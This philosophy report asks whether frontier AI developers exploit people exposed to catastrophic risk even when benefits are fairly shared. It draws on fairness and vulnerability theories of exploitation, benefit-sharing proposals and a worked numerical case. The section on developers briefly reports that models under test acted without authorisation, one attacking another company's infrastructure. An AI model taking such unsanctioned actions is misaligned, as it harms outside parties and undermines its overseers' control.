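# Power, domination and exploitation: whether AI developers exploit the people they expose to risk even when gains are fairly shared

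## The question, the parties and a worked case

In moral and political philosophy, to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own gain. Philosophers have mostly argued about exploitation in wages, rents and prices, where two sides strike a bargain and one gets a poor deal. AI developers could face the same charge in a more unusual situation. A few companies are working towards systems that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. Most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it. One obvious response is to give them a decent share of what AI earns. If the shares were fair, would the companies still be exploiting them?

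### The developers and the exposed

In this report, a developer is a company that builds the most capable AI systems and decides when to train and release them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Control over these decisions matters as much as the ability to build the systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after models under test had acted in the outside world without authorisation, in one case attacking the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The companies made these decisions themselves, within whatever limits the law sets.

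The exposed are living people who bear the risks of AI development without having agreed to them. If the risk is extinction, this group includes nearly everyone alive, even people who have never used a chatbot. It excludes a developer's own engineers, who share the risk but chose the work, and people not yet born, whose losses raise separate problems.

Researchers inside the companies put the danger well above zero. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, as City AM noted in *Anthropic researcher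 quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, which might arise once AI systems start improving themselves.

The 10 percent figure is one man's judgement, and nobody has a method for measuring such a risk, but it isn't an outlier. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of AI. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior employees worry more. He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. For a charge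 of exploitation, the exact number matters less than the fact that developers believe the risk is real and impose it anyway.

Coxon also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) carefully separates this complaint from the one in its headline. The complaint is not about money, which is most of what the current proposals offer.

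### Sharing the gains

Benefit-sharing means giving part of the gains from AI to the people exposed to its risks, as money, services or ownership. These gains are large. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund that would own stock in the biggest American AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50 percent tax that the companies would pay in stock. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. A 5 percent dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in America. A seven-member commission would hold voting shares and could use them to block decisions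 it judged harmful to the public.

According to Fortune (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law, but the principle behind it is gaining support, including from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies, though he could not support a 50 percent stake. By July he was suggesting a 5 percent stake in each of the leading companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund in April, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's own summary, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presents the ideas as a starting point for discussion.

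The reasons people give for these funds have little to do with danger. Sanders mentions the fear of catastrophe in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but he argues that humanity should share the proceeds of AI because developers built it from books, code, art and research that humanity produced in common. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* defends OpenAI's fund on the ground that as machines take over more of the work, wealth will flow to whoever owns the machines.

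Neither Sanders nor OpenAI argues that sharing the benefits of AI answers the people exposed to its risks, but the argument would go roughly like this. An exposed person complains that the developer is getting rich by gambling with their life. The developer replies that the exposed person is getting richer too, by more than enough to cover the risk. People accept risks from one another on those terms all the time. Pedestrians, for example, put up with the danger from trucks because trucks bring the groceries. If the gamble benefits everyone in expectation, and everyone gets a fair share, the complaint seems to lose its basis.

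Actual proposals fall short of this, since a dividend for Americans does nothing for people exposed to the risk in Lagos or Jakarta. The proposals also differ from one another in voting rights as well as percentage. Sanders's bill would hand over votes along with dividends. Writers at the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, object that a voluntary stake of the kind Altman describes would more likely carry no votes, leaving the public with "passive financial upside in place of any democratic say". So a developer could share its gains generously and still keep the power to decide alone how much risk others bear and what they receive for it.

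### What counts as exploitation

Philosophers disagree about what makes exploitation wrong, but they can start from a shared outline. According to Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, one party, A, exploits another, B, when three things hold together:

1. A benefits.
2. The benefit comes from a social relationship with B.
3. A gets it by taking advantage of B.

The first clause distinguishes exploiting someone from trying to. A man who offers to save a drowning child for a million dollars, then immediately withdraws the offer, has behaved exploitatively, but he has exploited nobody because he has gained nothing. "Benefits" here means that A does better than A would have done with no dealings at all. The second clause requires some meaningful causal interaction between A and B. The third clause is the moral one, but it is nearly empty until someone specifies which ways of taking advantage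 are wrong. A chess player who spots a weakness in an opponent's defence, for example, takes advantage of it without wronging anyone.

Vrousalis illustrates the outline with a case in which A finds B in a pit and could pull B out with little trouble, but will do it only if B pays a million euros or signs up to work in a sweatshop. B signs up. Vrousalis says that if this isn't wrongful exploitation, nothing is. Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong, and have variously blamed the unfair price, the use of B's helplessness, A's domination of B, and the social arrangements that let some people profit from others' lack of options.

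Developers plainly satisfy the first clause if their companies prosper. It is less clear that they satisfy the second, because many of the people they expose to risk will never buy anything from them or work for them. A pedestrian who walks under a badly secured crane stands in some relation to the builder, but it is unclear whether the builder profits from that relation or only profits while the pedestrian happens to be there. Sanders's point about common knowledge would supply one link, since developers train their models on what the exposed have written. It is harder to say whether imposing risk is itself the right kind of link.

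The case of B in the pit is philosophically interesting because B is better off for signing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than before, and worse off than she had a right to be. Slavery is the plain example, and we can condemn it without a theory of exploitation. Mutually beneficial exploitation leaves both sides better off. For example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather have her life than the money, so she is better off than she would have been with no sale, but worse off than with a fair one. Most people still think the seller has wronged her.

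Each side's gain is a share of the surplus, which is the total net gain from an activity compared with its not taking place. Suppose someone would sell an old television for $50 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. The sale creates a surplus of $50 whatever the price. The price determines only how they divide it, and at $75 they split it evenly.

An arrangement can benefit everyone and still divide the gains badly. In another of Vrousalis's examples, A and B live off common land and have 5 units of goods each. A fences the land and hires B, who does all the work. A ends up with 100 and B with 6, so A takes 95 of the 96-unit surplus and B takes 1. B has gained, but an equal split of the same output would have given them 53 each. B's fallback (what a party has if there is no agreement) matters too. B could live off the commons before the fence went up, but depends on A afterwards. Vrousalis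 describes the study of exploitation as largely concerned with the "control and distribution of the surplus". A has both control and most of the surplus here, so the example cannot show which of the two makes the arrangement objectionable.

All these cases involve two people and a deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of exploitation transactional, because the unfairness belongs to a particular exchange. Exploitation can also be structural, when the rules of a whole system unfairly favour one group over another, as Marx thought the institutions of capitalism did. The two can occur together, as when an unjust system puts someone in a weak position and someone else then drives a hard bargain with them. The distinction matters for AI because a developer has no contract with most of the people it exposes to risk, so there may be no transaction with them to judge unfair.

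Conduct that is exploitative in the moral sense is at least pro tanto wrong, which means that something counts against it, though other considerations can outweigh it. If AI cured most cancers, that might justify exposing people to some risk even if doing so exploited them. They would still have a grievance, and perhaps a claim to something in return.

### A worked case

The following case is invented, and its figures estimate nothing. All of them are per exposed person, in units of money.

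A developer can run a project that will yield 50. The project carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, which would fall on the exposed and which each of them values as a loss of 1,000. The expected cost is therefore 1 percent of 1,000, or 10, and the surplus is 50 minus 10, or 40. The fallback is no project, which leaves both sides at zero. The developer collects the 50 and pays the exposed in advance. Any payment above 10 and below 50 leaves both sides ahead in expectation, and the developer might choose either of these two:

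| | Payment to each exposed person | Expected cost to that person | Net gain to that person | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided division | 12 | 10 | 2 | 38 |
| Equal division | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the lopsided division the developer takes 95 percent of the surplus. It resembles the fenced commons, with a small gain for one side and a huge one for the other. In the equal division each exposed person gets half of the surplus that the project generates per head. (The developer collects its 20 once for every person exposed, so it still ends up vastly richer than any of them.)

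The numbers in this case favor the developer. If the yield stays at 50 and the loss at 1,000, but the probability of the loss rises to the 5 percent of the AI Impacts survey, the expected loss is 50 and the surplus disappears. At Hubinger's 10 percent, the expected loss is 100, and no division of the yield could leave both sides better off. For someone who accepts those odds, the yield would have to be much larger before the question of fair shares arose. The case assumes that the project is worth running in order to identify the objections that remain even then.

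Under the equal division, the net 20 in the table is an expected gain that nobody actually receives. An exposed person has a 99 percent chance of ending up 30 ahead and a 1 percent chance of ending up 970 behind. If the catastrophe is extinction, it kills everyone at once, leaving no lucky people to compensate the unlucky.

The figure of 1,000 is the most doubtful one, and philosophers and economists dispute whether a catastrophe can be priced this way. Economists commonly price deadly risks by looking at how much extra people want for bearing a small one, then scaling up. But a woman who would accept 10 for a 1 percent chance of death has not agreed to die for 1,000, and might refuse to die for any sum. Her neighbour may want far more than she does for the same risk. And the end of humanity arguably destroys things that a sum of individual losses leaves out, such as everything later generations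 would have done. Defenders of the method usually reply that people and governments trade money against lives whenever they decide how safe to make a road, so refusing to name a price only hides it. The case assumes this price is right. That gives benefit-sharing its best chance, since a payment based on too low a figure would be unfair for familiar reasons.

In both rows of the table, the developer alone decides whether to run the project, how much risk to impose and how much to pay. It asked nobody, and the people exposed to the risk could not have refused. It chose to pay 30 but could have chosen 12. Does a person who receives 30 still have grounds for complaint?

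## Exploitation as an unfair division of gains

On the fairness account, the answer is no, provided that 30 is a fair share. This account holds that to exploit people is to take an unfair share of the gains from dealing with them, or to gain from an unjust distribution of assets. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, reports that most philosophers think unfair division is at least part of what exploitation is, but doubts that it is what makes exploitation wrong. The view is appealing because it explains how someone can have a grievance about a deal that made her better off, and because it offers an obvious remedy, which is to pay her more.

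### How a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair

Vrousalis's fenced commons needs only three pairs of numbers:

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both live off the commons | 5 | 5 |
| A fences the land and hires B | 100 | 6 |
| Same output, shared equally | 53 | 53 |

B gains 1 by working for A, but an equal division would leave B 47 better off and A 47 worse off. Fairness theorists think the comparison with the equal division is the one that matters.

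The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed. He argued that when both sides gain, neither gains at the other's expense, so mutually beneficial exploitation is a "free-floating evil", bad without being bad for anyone. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on exploitation has a good reply. After a blizzard, a hardware store doubles the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer who badly needs a shovel buys one and is better off for it, but she is still $15 poorer than if the store had charged the normal price, as it could have. Suppose instead that two patients need a transfusion and the only available blood matches one of them. Giving that patient the blood is bad for nobody, because no arrangement would help the other. The shovel buyer has a complaint because a better arrangement for her was available. An exposed person who nets 2 from the lopsided division has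 the same complaint, because the developer could have given her 20.

Defenders of hard bargains also appeal to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. Nobody blames a man for staying home after a hurricane. If he instead drives into the disaster area and sells generators at a huge markup, his customers are better off, so the defenders argue that this can't be worse than doing nothing. Most exploitation theorists think this argument is flawed but disagree about why. The current Stanford entry notes that one could also accept it and conclude that staying home is worse than people suppose.

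Developers can't use the claim either way, because it covers only deals that both sides consent to, that impose no costs on outsiders, and that the seller had a right not to make. The generator seller who stays home leaves people as they were, but a developer that makes no deal with the people it puts at risk may run its project anyway, and then they bear the risk and get nothing in return.

### What a fair share might be

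The simplest standard is an equal split of the surplus. Suppose a worker would do an hour's work for anything above the $2 she needs to survive, and that hour is worth $10 to her employer. If the employer pays $3, it keeps $7 of the $8 surplus, and this may seem to be what's wrong with the job. An equal split would set the wage at $6.

Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that costs the seller almost nothing, and she values her life at $1 million. The seller gains about $1,000, while the hiker gains $999,000, or 99.9 percent of the surplus. If exploiting someone means taking most of the surplus, then, as the Stanford entry points out, the hiker is exploiting the seller. The price that would split the gains equally is $500,000, so by this standard the seller is charging far too little.

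An exploiter often has less to gain than the victim, which is why only the exploiter can walk away. Developers could easily end up in the seller's position. If AI cured a common cancer, patients might value the cure at many times what they paid for it, and the developer could truthfully say that the public had received most of the gains. That wouldn't show that the price was fair, because the hiker also received most of the gains and $1,000 was still an unfair price.

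In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer compared the actual price with the price that informed people under no special pressure would reach in a competitive market, rather than comparing the two sides' gains with each other. Richard (2021), in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, explains the idea through one of Wertheimer's cases. Joe is stranded in a snowstorm and would pay up to 100 to get out. Jane would tow him for 50 but no less. If Jane is greedy and nobody else can help, she can charge 100. Then Ann arrives with another truck. Unless the two women collude, they undercut each other until the price reaches 50. Joe still has no real choice about being towed, and his rescuer still earns money from his bad luck, but she can't take unfair advantage of him because he could turn to the other one.

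This view explains why $1,000 is an outrageous price for the hiker's water, however much the hiker gains by paying it, since water costs very little wherever sellers compete. It also explains why a café in the desert, an example from Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025), can sell water to thirsty walkers without exploiting them. The café charges roughly what customers pay elsewhere, which is far less than the walkers would pay if they had to. It doesn't matter who is richer, so a shopkeeper can exploit a millionaire by overcharging for a snow shovel.

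The idea is older than Wertheimer. In 1661 John Locke wrote that if anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. But he also thought that a merchant could sell corn in a nearly starving town at whatever price prevailed there, if the buyers could afford it. Many people will find the second claim much harder to accept, and it exposes a weakness in Wertheimer's standard. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, relays the philosopher Ruth Sample's objection that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair one. People can be badly paid even in a perfectly competitive market. Vrousalis imagines a society with many women and very few men, in which women work long hours raising babies for pay while men work little and earn high salaries. The women still look exploited, even though no barrier to competition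 keeps their pay down.

Perhaps the right market to imagine is a just one. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and nobody has wronged her. If a thief took her lunch, the same high price looks worse. But this repair requires a theory of justice first, and the imagined market then explains much less of what makes a price fair.

Wertheimer did not write about AI, and his standard is hard to apply to it because no market sets a price for exposure to a risk of extinction. In the worked case, an exposed person would accept anything above 10 and the developer would pay anything below 50. If rival developers had to bid for permission, the price would rise towards 50. If exposed people could undercut one another, it would fall towards 10. They can't do this as Jane and Ann can, who compete because Joe needs only one of them. A developer would need everybody's permission, since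 it has no way to endanger only the half of humanity that asks for least.

In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), Mikhail Valdman adds a condition about the victim. He argues that the deepest wrong of exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse an offer. The desert café doesn't exploit its customers, because it takes only a normal profit even though they can't reasonably refuse. Nor is a collector exploited when he pays an excessive price for a rare stamp, because he could reasonably have refused. Valdman's view is still a fairness account, since he denies that a duty not to take advantage of people's vulnerability can fully explain the wrong.

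The people exposed to risk seem to fit the second half of his definition, since a developer that never makes them an offer gives them nothing to refuse. The first half is about whether the 20 that the developer keeps in the equal division is excessive, and that depends on what it was entitled to before it paid anyone.

### What happens if there is no deal

A party that does well without a deal can hold out for more, so each side's fallback shapes what it gets from a bargain. The mathematician John Nash gave the standard account of this in 1950. In his solution, the two sides agree on the terms that maximize the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If a phone's owner would sell for $100 and a buyer would pay $200, then at $150 each gains $50 and the product is 2,500. At $160 the seller gains $60 and the buyer $40, and the product falls to 2,400. When an extra dollar is worth the same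 to both sides, Nash's rule splits the gains equally.

In the worked case, both fallbacks are zero if nothing happens without an agreement. With a payment of *p*, the developer gains 50 − *p* and the exposed person gains *p* − 10. The product of these gains is largest when *p* is 30, which gives 20 × 20 = 400. A payment of 12 gives only 38 × 2 = 76.

All of this assumes that the developer needs an agreement. Suppose instead that it can go ahead without paying anyone. Its fallback is then 50, and the exposed person's is minus 10. These add up to 40, the entire surplus, so an agreement could only move money from the developer to the exposed person. The developer would refuse it, and the exposed person would gain nothing by bargaining.

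Even some leverage might not get them very far. Suppose that they can't stop the project, but can sue and protest enough to cost the developer 10. A settlement would save that 10, and an equal split of the saving gives each side 5. Here are all three bargains:

| If there is no agreement | Developer's fallback | Exposed person's fallback | Payment agreed | Developer ends with | Exposed person ends with |
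|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer goes ahead, with lawsuits | 40 | −10 | 5 | 45 | −5 |
| Developer goes ahead unopposed | 50 | −10 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

The project, the risk and the bargaining rule are the same in every row, so only the difference in fallbacks determines whether the people exposed to the risk gain or lose overall.

So a rule for splitting gains can't by itself determine what is fair. The Stanford entry makes the same point about the phone. Suppose its owner is selling because burglars emptied her hotel room and she needs cash tonight. With more time she might get as much as $1,000, but only one buyer is available. Nash's rule takes her desperation as given and produces a low price. A fairness theorist who finds that price unfair has to say what the owner's bargaining position should have been.

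The people exposed will say that nobody may risk their lives without asking, so the just fallback is that the project doesn't go ahead. The developer will reply that people, such as truck drivers, constantly put others at risk without permission, and that society would stop if they couldn't. If the developer had the right to impose this risk, any payment would be generous, just as my neighbour owes me nothing for driving past my house. Before dividing the gains, a fairness theorist therefore has to settle the dispute over whether the developer has a right to impose a risk of killing everyone, as drivers have a right to impose the ordinary risks of traffic.

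Choosing a just fallback also lets the equal split handle the desert case. If the seller has a duty to give a dying hiker water at cost, the hiker was already entitled to a gain of about $1 million. Measured from that fallback, the sale creates no surplus to share, and the $1,000 is money the seller has taken from her. Some libertarians will reject this reply because they deny that there is any duty to rescue.

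### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer moved the argument from prices to property. In work published in 1982 he suggested testing for exploitation by imagining that a group leaves society and takes some share of its assets along. As the Stanford entry sets it out, group A exploits group B when:

1. B would be better off than it is now under a hypothetically feasible alternative in which it withdrew.
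2. A would be worse off than it is now under that alternative.
3. A is in a relationship of dominance to B.

Roemer later added that A must also be worse off if it withdrew with its own assets, to ensure that A gains at B's expense.

B may take different things along depending on the kind of exploitation. To test for feudal exploitation, serfs leave with their own land and labour, and no longer have to work for the lord. To test for capitalist exploitation, workers leave with an equal share per person of everything that can change hands, such as land and machines. To test for what Roemer called socialist exploitation, they also take an equal share of skills and talents.

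Roemer does not think people have to be desperate to be exploited. In one of his cases, which Vrousalis recounts, two people can each live decently off their own plot without doing any work. One plot is far more productive than the other when farmed. Its owner hires the other person, pays him slightly more than he had before, and lives off the rest without working. Nobody forces the worker to accept, but Roemer still thinks the arrangement is exploitative because the two started with unequal land.

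The test depends heavily on what B is allowed to take. In the fenced commons example, if B withdraws to the old way of life, B gets 5 instead of 6, so the first condition fails and A isn't exploiting anyone. If B withdraws with half the land, and half the land yields half the new output, B gets 53. A can then have no more than 53, down from 100, and the first two conditions hold. People who agree on every fact about the fence can therefore disagree about whether A is exploiting B because they disagree about who should own the land.

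Roemer did not apply the test to developers, but doing so gives a similar result. The test needs only a hypothetical exit, so it can be applied even though nobody can really withdraw from a risk of extinction. Suppose leaving means escaping the risk and taking nothing. The exposed would get 0, which is less than the 2 they net even from the lopsided division. The first condition therefore fails, and neither division counts as exploitation under this test.

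If the exposed people could leave with an equal share per person of the chips, data and models, and run the project themselves, it would still yield 50 for each of them at an expected loss of 10. The developer's owners are a tiny fraction of the people involved, so nearly all of the net gain of 40 would go to the exposed, compared with the 20 they get from the equal division. The developer's engineers would keep their skills, so the exposed might manage less than 40, but they would still be better off with anything over 20. An equal split between a company and each person it endangers is very unequal among people, because the company collects half of the gain from each of billions of people.

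On this version of the test, a payment of 30 could still leave the people exposed to risk with a complaint about distribution, depending on whether they have a claim to the assets. Sanders's argument from common knowledge is meant to show that they do. If he is right, the remedy is a larger payment or a larger stake, which is still a way of sharing the gains.

The third condition, dominance, responds to cases like one invented by the philosopher Jon Elster. A puritan group works long hours, but only because its members enjoy looking down on a lazy group next door, whom they believe to be damned. The lazy group works little because its members mistakenly blame the puritans' grim way of life on hard work rather than religion. The groups never trade. If the lazy group left with its share of the assets, it would be better off and the puritans would be worse off, so the first two conditions hold,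 but surely neither group is exploiting the other. Requiring dominance gives the right answer, but dominance has no obvious connection with property, and Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of it. Vrousalis, who builds his own theory on domination, drops the requirement of unjust property.

### If the share is fair

Fairness theorists disagree about how much a developer should pay the people it exposes to risk, but they agree that once it has paid them their fair share, it is no longer exploiting them.

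The view that exploitation requires an unfair division of gains is plausible. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation doesn't exploit the patient, even though the patient would agree to almost anything. Ferguson (2020) makes the point in *Are we all exploiters?* with the case of the person stuck in a pit. If the rescuer asked only a fair price, it would be hard to see any exploitation.

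Ferguson thinks that exploitation takes more than unfairness. He gives the example of his bus commute, on a ticket that costs, say, $5. The ride's value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same, so the gains almost never divide evenly. If every unfair deal were exploitation, he and the bus company would be exploiting each other on different mornings, and neither could easily tell who was exploiting whom. He therefore adds that exploiters must believe that their gains wrong the other party, or be culpably unaware of it. Unfairness is still necessary, though, so a fair share would end the exploitation.

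In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about people buying and selling mugs, from 0 for not at all exploitative to 100. Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other and when one side had a monopoly, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, and the public to unequal gains. So people do object to unequal gains, as the fairness account holds, but these results suggest that equalising the gains would not remove the whole objection. People may be wrong, though, and selling mugs is very different from risking everyone's life.

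### Whether unfair division is the real wrong

Ferguson challenges this account more directly in a later paper, *Exploitation's grounding problem*. He grants that an unfair division is pro tanto wrong, but argues that valid consent cancels that wrong, much as a boxer's consent keeps an opponent's punches from being assault.

His example is an old smartwatch with a fair price of $75. He could sell it to his neighbour for $75 or give it to her. If he can validly agree to either, it would be strange if he couldn't validly agree to sell it for $20. People can also consent to buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, so it would be odd if they couldn't consent to an unfair deal that leaves them better off.

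An opponent might say that nobody can waive the right to fair terms, just as workers can't sign away the minimum wage. Ferguson replies that such a right would have to rest on the worker's interests, which suffer even more if nobody hires her. Yet most people think employers have no general duty to hire, so it is unclear why her interests would give her a right against a bad job offer but not against getting no offer at all.

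One answer is that a right she can't waive may change the offers she gets. An employer who needs workers and can't legally pay $3 may pay $6 instead. The Stanford entry makes a similar argument for banning extortionate prices by a lone rescuer, who might then accept a reasonable one. The argument fails where competition has already pushed wages as high as employers can go. It also shows only that unwaivable rights can be useful. Ferguson could accept that and still deny that a worker who validly accepts $3 has been wronged.

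For Ferguson, then, an unfair division wrongs someone only when her consent is invalid because of fraud, coercion or pressure that severely impairs her judgement. In those cases something else has already gone wrong. If a rescuer who has a duty to help threatens to leave a woman in a pit unless she pays a fortune, the threat both invalidates her consent and lets him charge so much. The unfair price is a real wrong, but it depends on the threat. Unfairness alone doesn't invalidate consent. A well-paid professor who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography, knowing what she is agreeing to, consents as freely as anyone does.

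Ferguson writes about deals with an identifiable exploiter and victim, and says his argument does not straightforwardly cover theories like Roemer's. He doesn't discuss AI. If we apply the argument to developers anyway, it does not excuse them, since the people they expose to risk have consented to nothing and an unfair division would still wrong them. But it changes which complaint comes first. Raising the payment from 12 to 30 would address the unfair division but not the lack of consent.

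Fairness theorists can reply that Ferguson's idea of unfairness is too narrow. A deal can be unfair because of its terms or because of how the parties came to agree. Philosophers call the second kind procedural unfairness, and fraud and coercion are natural examples. Wertheimer's standard already includes some of this, since he asks what people would agree to if they were informed and unpressured. The older Stanford entry goes further and suggests that exploitation always needs some defect in the process, because a hospital doesn't exploit its volunteers merely by not paying them. On this broader view, Ferguson has found a second form of unfairness, which is compatible with the fairness account of exploitation.

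However, if the process has to be fair as well, a developer that decides alone to pay 30 may still be treating people unfairly. A fair payment then no longer guarantees that the exploitation has ended, and the defender of benefit-sharing wanted that guarantee.

A fairness theorist could keep this view by insisting that a bad process matters to exploitation only when someone profits from it. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car for the day without asking and leaves her the going rental rate. She has every right to be furious, but he gained no more than he would have from an honest deal, so he hasn't exploited her.

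## Exploitation as taking advantage of people one should protect

Suppose the man who took the car chose that neighbour because she was in hospital and couldn't stop him. He still leaves her the going rental rate, so the price is as fair as before, but it now seems more plausible that he exploited her. The vulnerability account explains this by defining exploitation as using someone's weakness for gain when one ought to protect them or leave the weakness unused. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Robert Goodin and Allen Wood.

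### Using a situation and using a person

Goodin set out his theory in a 1987 essay, *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person*. As Ferguson explains in *The Paradox of Exploitation* (2013), Goodin first defines exploitation broadly, as taking advantage of an unusual situation. People who hand out advertising flyers at the gates of a concert exploit the concert by using a crowd that came for the music. This may be annoying, but it needn't be wrong. Exploiting a person, by contrast, is always pro tanto wrong. It also requires the exploiter to use superior bargaining power to extract a benefit, not merely to have it.

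We can exploit a feature of a person without exploiting the person. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, gives the example of a footballer who takes advantage of an opponent's poor dribbling. Goodin thinks that stealing from someone by taking advantage of their blindness or honesty does exploit the person, because it uses these features unfairly.

Goodin rejects most of the obvious answers to what makes the use unfair. If it were coercion, exploitation would be no different from theft. It can't be a failure to give something back, because then accepting a gift would be exploitation. Manipulation doesn't explain it either, because manipulation works by deception and plenty of exploitation happens in the open. Using people without their consent isn't enough, because someone at an outdoor event can shelter in a larger spectator's shadow without exploiting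 him. The answer can't be harm, because some exploitation is mutually beneficial.

Goodin concludes that the unfairness lies in playing for advantage when one shouldn't. He thinks it is wrong to press an advantage against four kinds of people:

- people who have given up playing for advantage themselves, such as a friend who trusts you to name the price
- people who can't play at all, such as a small child
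- people who are no match for you
- people whose grave misfortune is the source of your advantage, such as the hiker dying of thirst

The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised a counterexample to the list, a robber baron who has renounced his ruthless tactics but kept his fortune. It seems fair to go on competing with him.

### The duty to protect

Goodin thinks that pressing an advantage in any of these cases violates the same duty to protect the vulnerable, which he defends at length in *Protecting the Vulnerable*. Most people believe they owe more to their families, friends and anyone they have made a promise to than to strangers. Goodin thinks these special obligations are examples of a more general one. If your interests depend on what I do, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and its strength depends strictly on how much I can affect them.

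Goodin thinks it doesn't matter how you came to depend on me. The responsibility falls on whoever has the last clear chance to prevent the harm, and failing to act can be as bad as acting. He also thinks we must do whatever we can to stop others from taking unfair advantage of the vulnerable.

Ruth Sample objected that Goodin's principle would leave the rich with an enormous moral debt, because they can now find out about countless starving strangers and could save many of them. Goodin had replied in advance that people near us are usually more vulnerable to us than people far away. That reply wouldn't help a developer whose products could kill people on every continent.

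Vulnerability in Goodin's sense is always vulnerability to someone, with respect to some threat. Villagers who live under a volcano are in danger, but nobody controls the eruption. Vrousalis contrasts them with people stuck in a deep pit with frequent mudslides, where a man at the top has a rope. Their safety depends on what he decides to do.

Dependence on someone doesn't always make a person exploitable. The older Stanford entry quotes four conditions from a later work by Goodin, all of which must hold:

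1. The relationship is unequal.
2. The weaker party needs what the stronger party supplies.
3. The weaker party depends on that particular supplier.
4. The supplier has discretion over whether to provide it.

The owner of the only well in a desert meets all four conditions with respect to anyone who lives nearby. A second well with an honest owner would remove the third condition, and a law requiring the first owner to sell water at cost would remove the fourth. Either change would protect the neighbours, even though they would need water as much as before.

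### Wood and degradation

On Wood's account, exploitation doesn't require a prior duty to protect. He argued in a 1995 essay that exploiting people means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that we consider this shameful to do and degrading to undergo. He denied that exploitation is unjust by definition. His *Unjust Exploitation* (2016) held that using a vulnerability for one's own ends can be wrong even when it isn't unjust.

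Daniel Susser's *Exploitation in the Platform Age* uses the desert hiker to support this idea. Because the hiker gets most of the surplus, Susser thinks that degradation, not unfairness, explains what is wrong with the sale. He rules out unfairness too quickly, since the price is already unfair by Wertheimer's standard. But Wood is right that a seller who sees a dying man as a business opportunity has the wrong attitude towards him. The seller would still have that attitude if a price cap held the charge to $2.

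### Applying the conditions to developers

Wood applied his account to wage labour and surrogate motherhood. Susser extends the idea of exploitation to technology companies, including ride-hailing firms whose drivers lack other work and can't tell how an app sets their pay. Those drivers at least have a deal with the company, and none of these writers takes the further step of applying Goodin's conditions to people who merely live with a risk. These people need a developer to protect them, for example by testing carefully, maintaining good security and being willing to stop.

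The relationship between a developer and any one exposed person is unequal. The dependence isn't mutual even though the developer's staff would die in the same catastrophe, because an ordinary person in Jakarta can do almost nothing to endanger them. The public as a whole has more leverage, since developers need customers.

People exposed to the risk also need the protection, if the danger is real, because survival is among the most basic needs. Exploitation may not even require need. In a case from *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019), Mark Zuckerberg knows an embarrassing secret about Bill Gates and makes him mow a lawn for a year in return for keeping it quiet. Vrousalis thinks Zuckerberg exploits Gates even though Gates is not in need.

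AI is an unusual case because people need developers to protect them from a danger the developers created. Someone who digs a pit and owns the only rope seems to owe the person who falls in more than a passer-by with a rope would. Goodin's principle doesn't imply this, because it bases the strength of each person's duty on how much they can help, regardless of how the victim got there. So his theory, though it sounds demanding, may understate what developers owe unless we add an ordinary duty not to endanger people.

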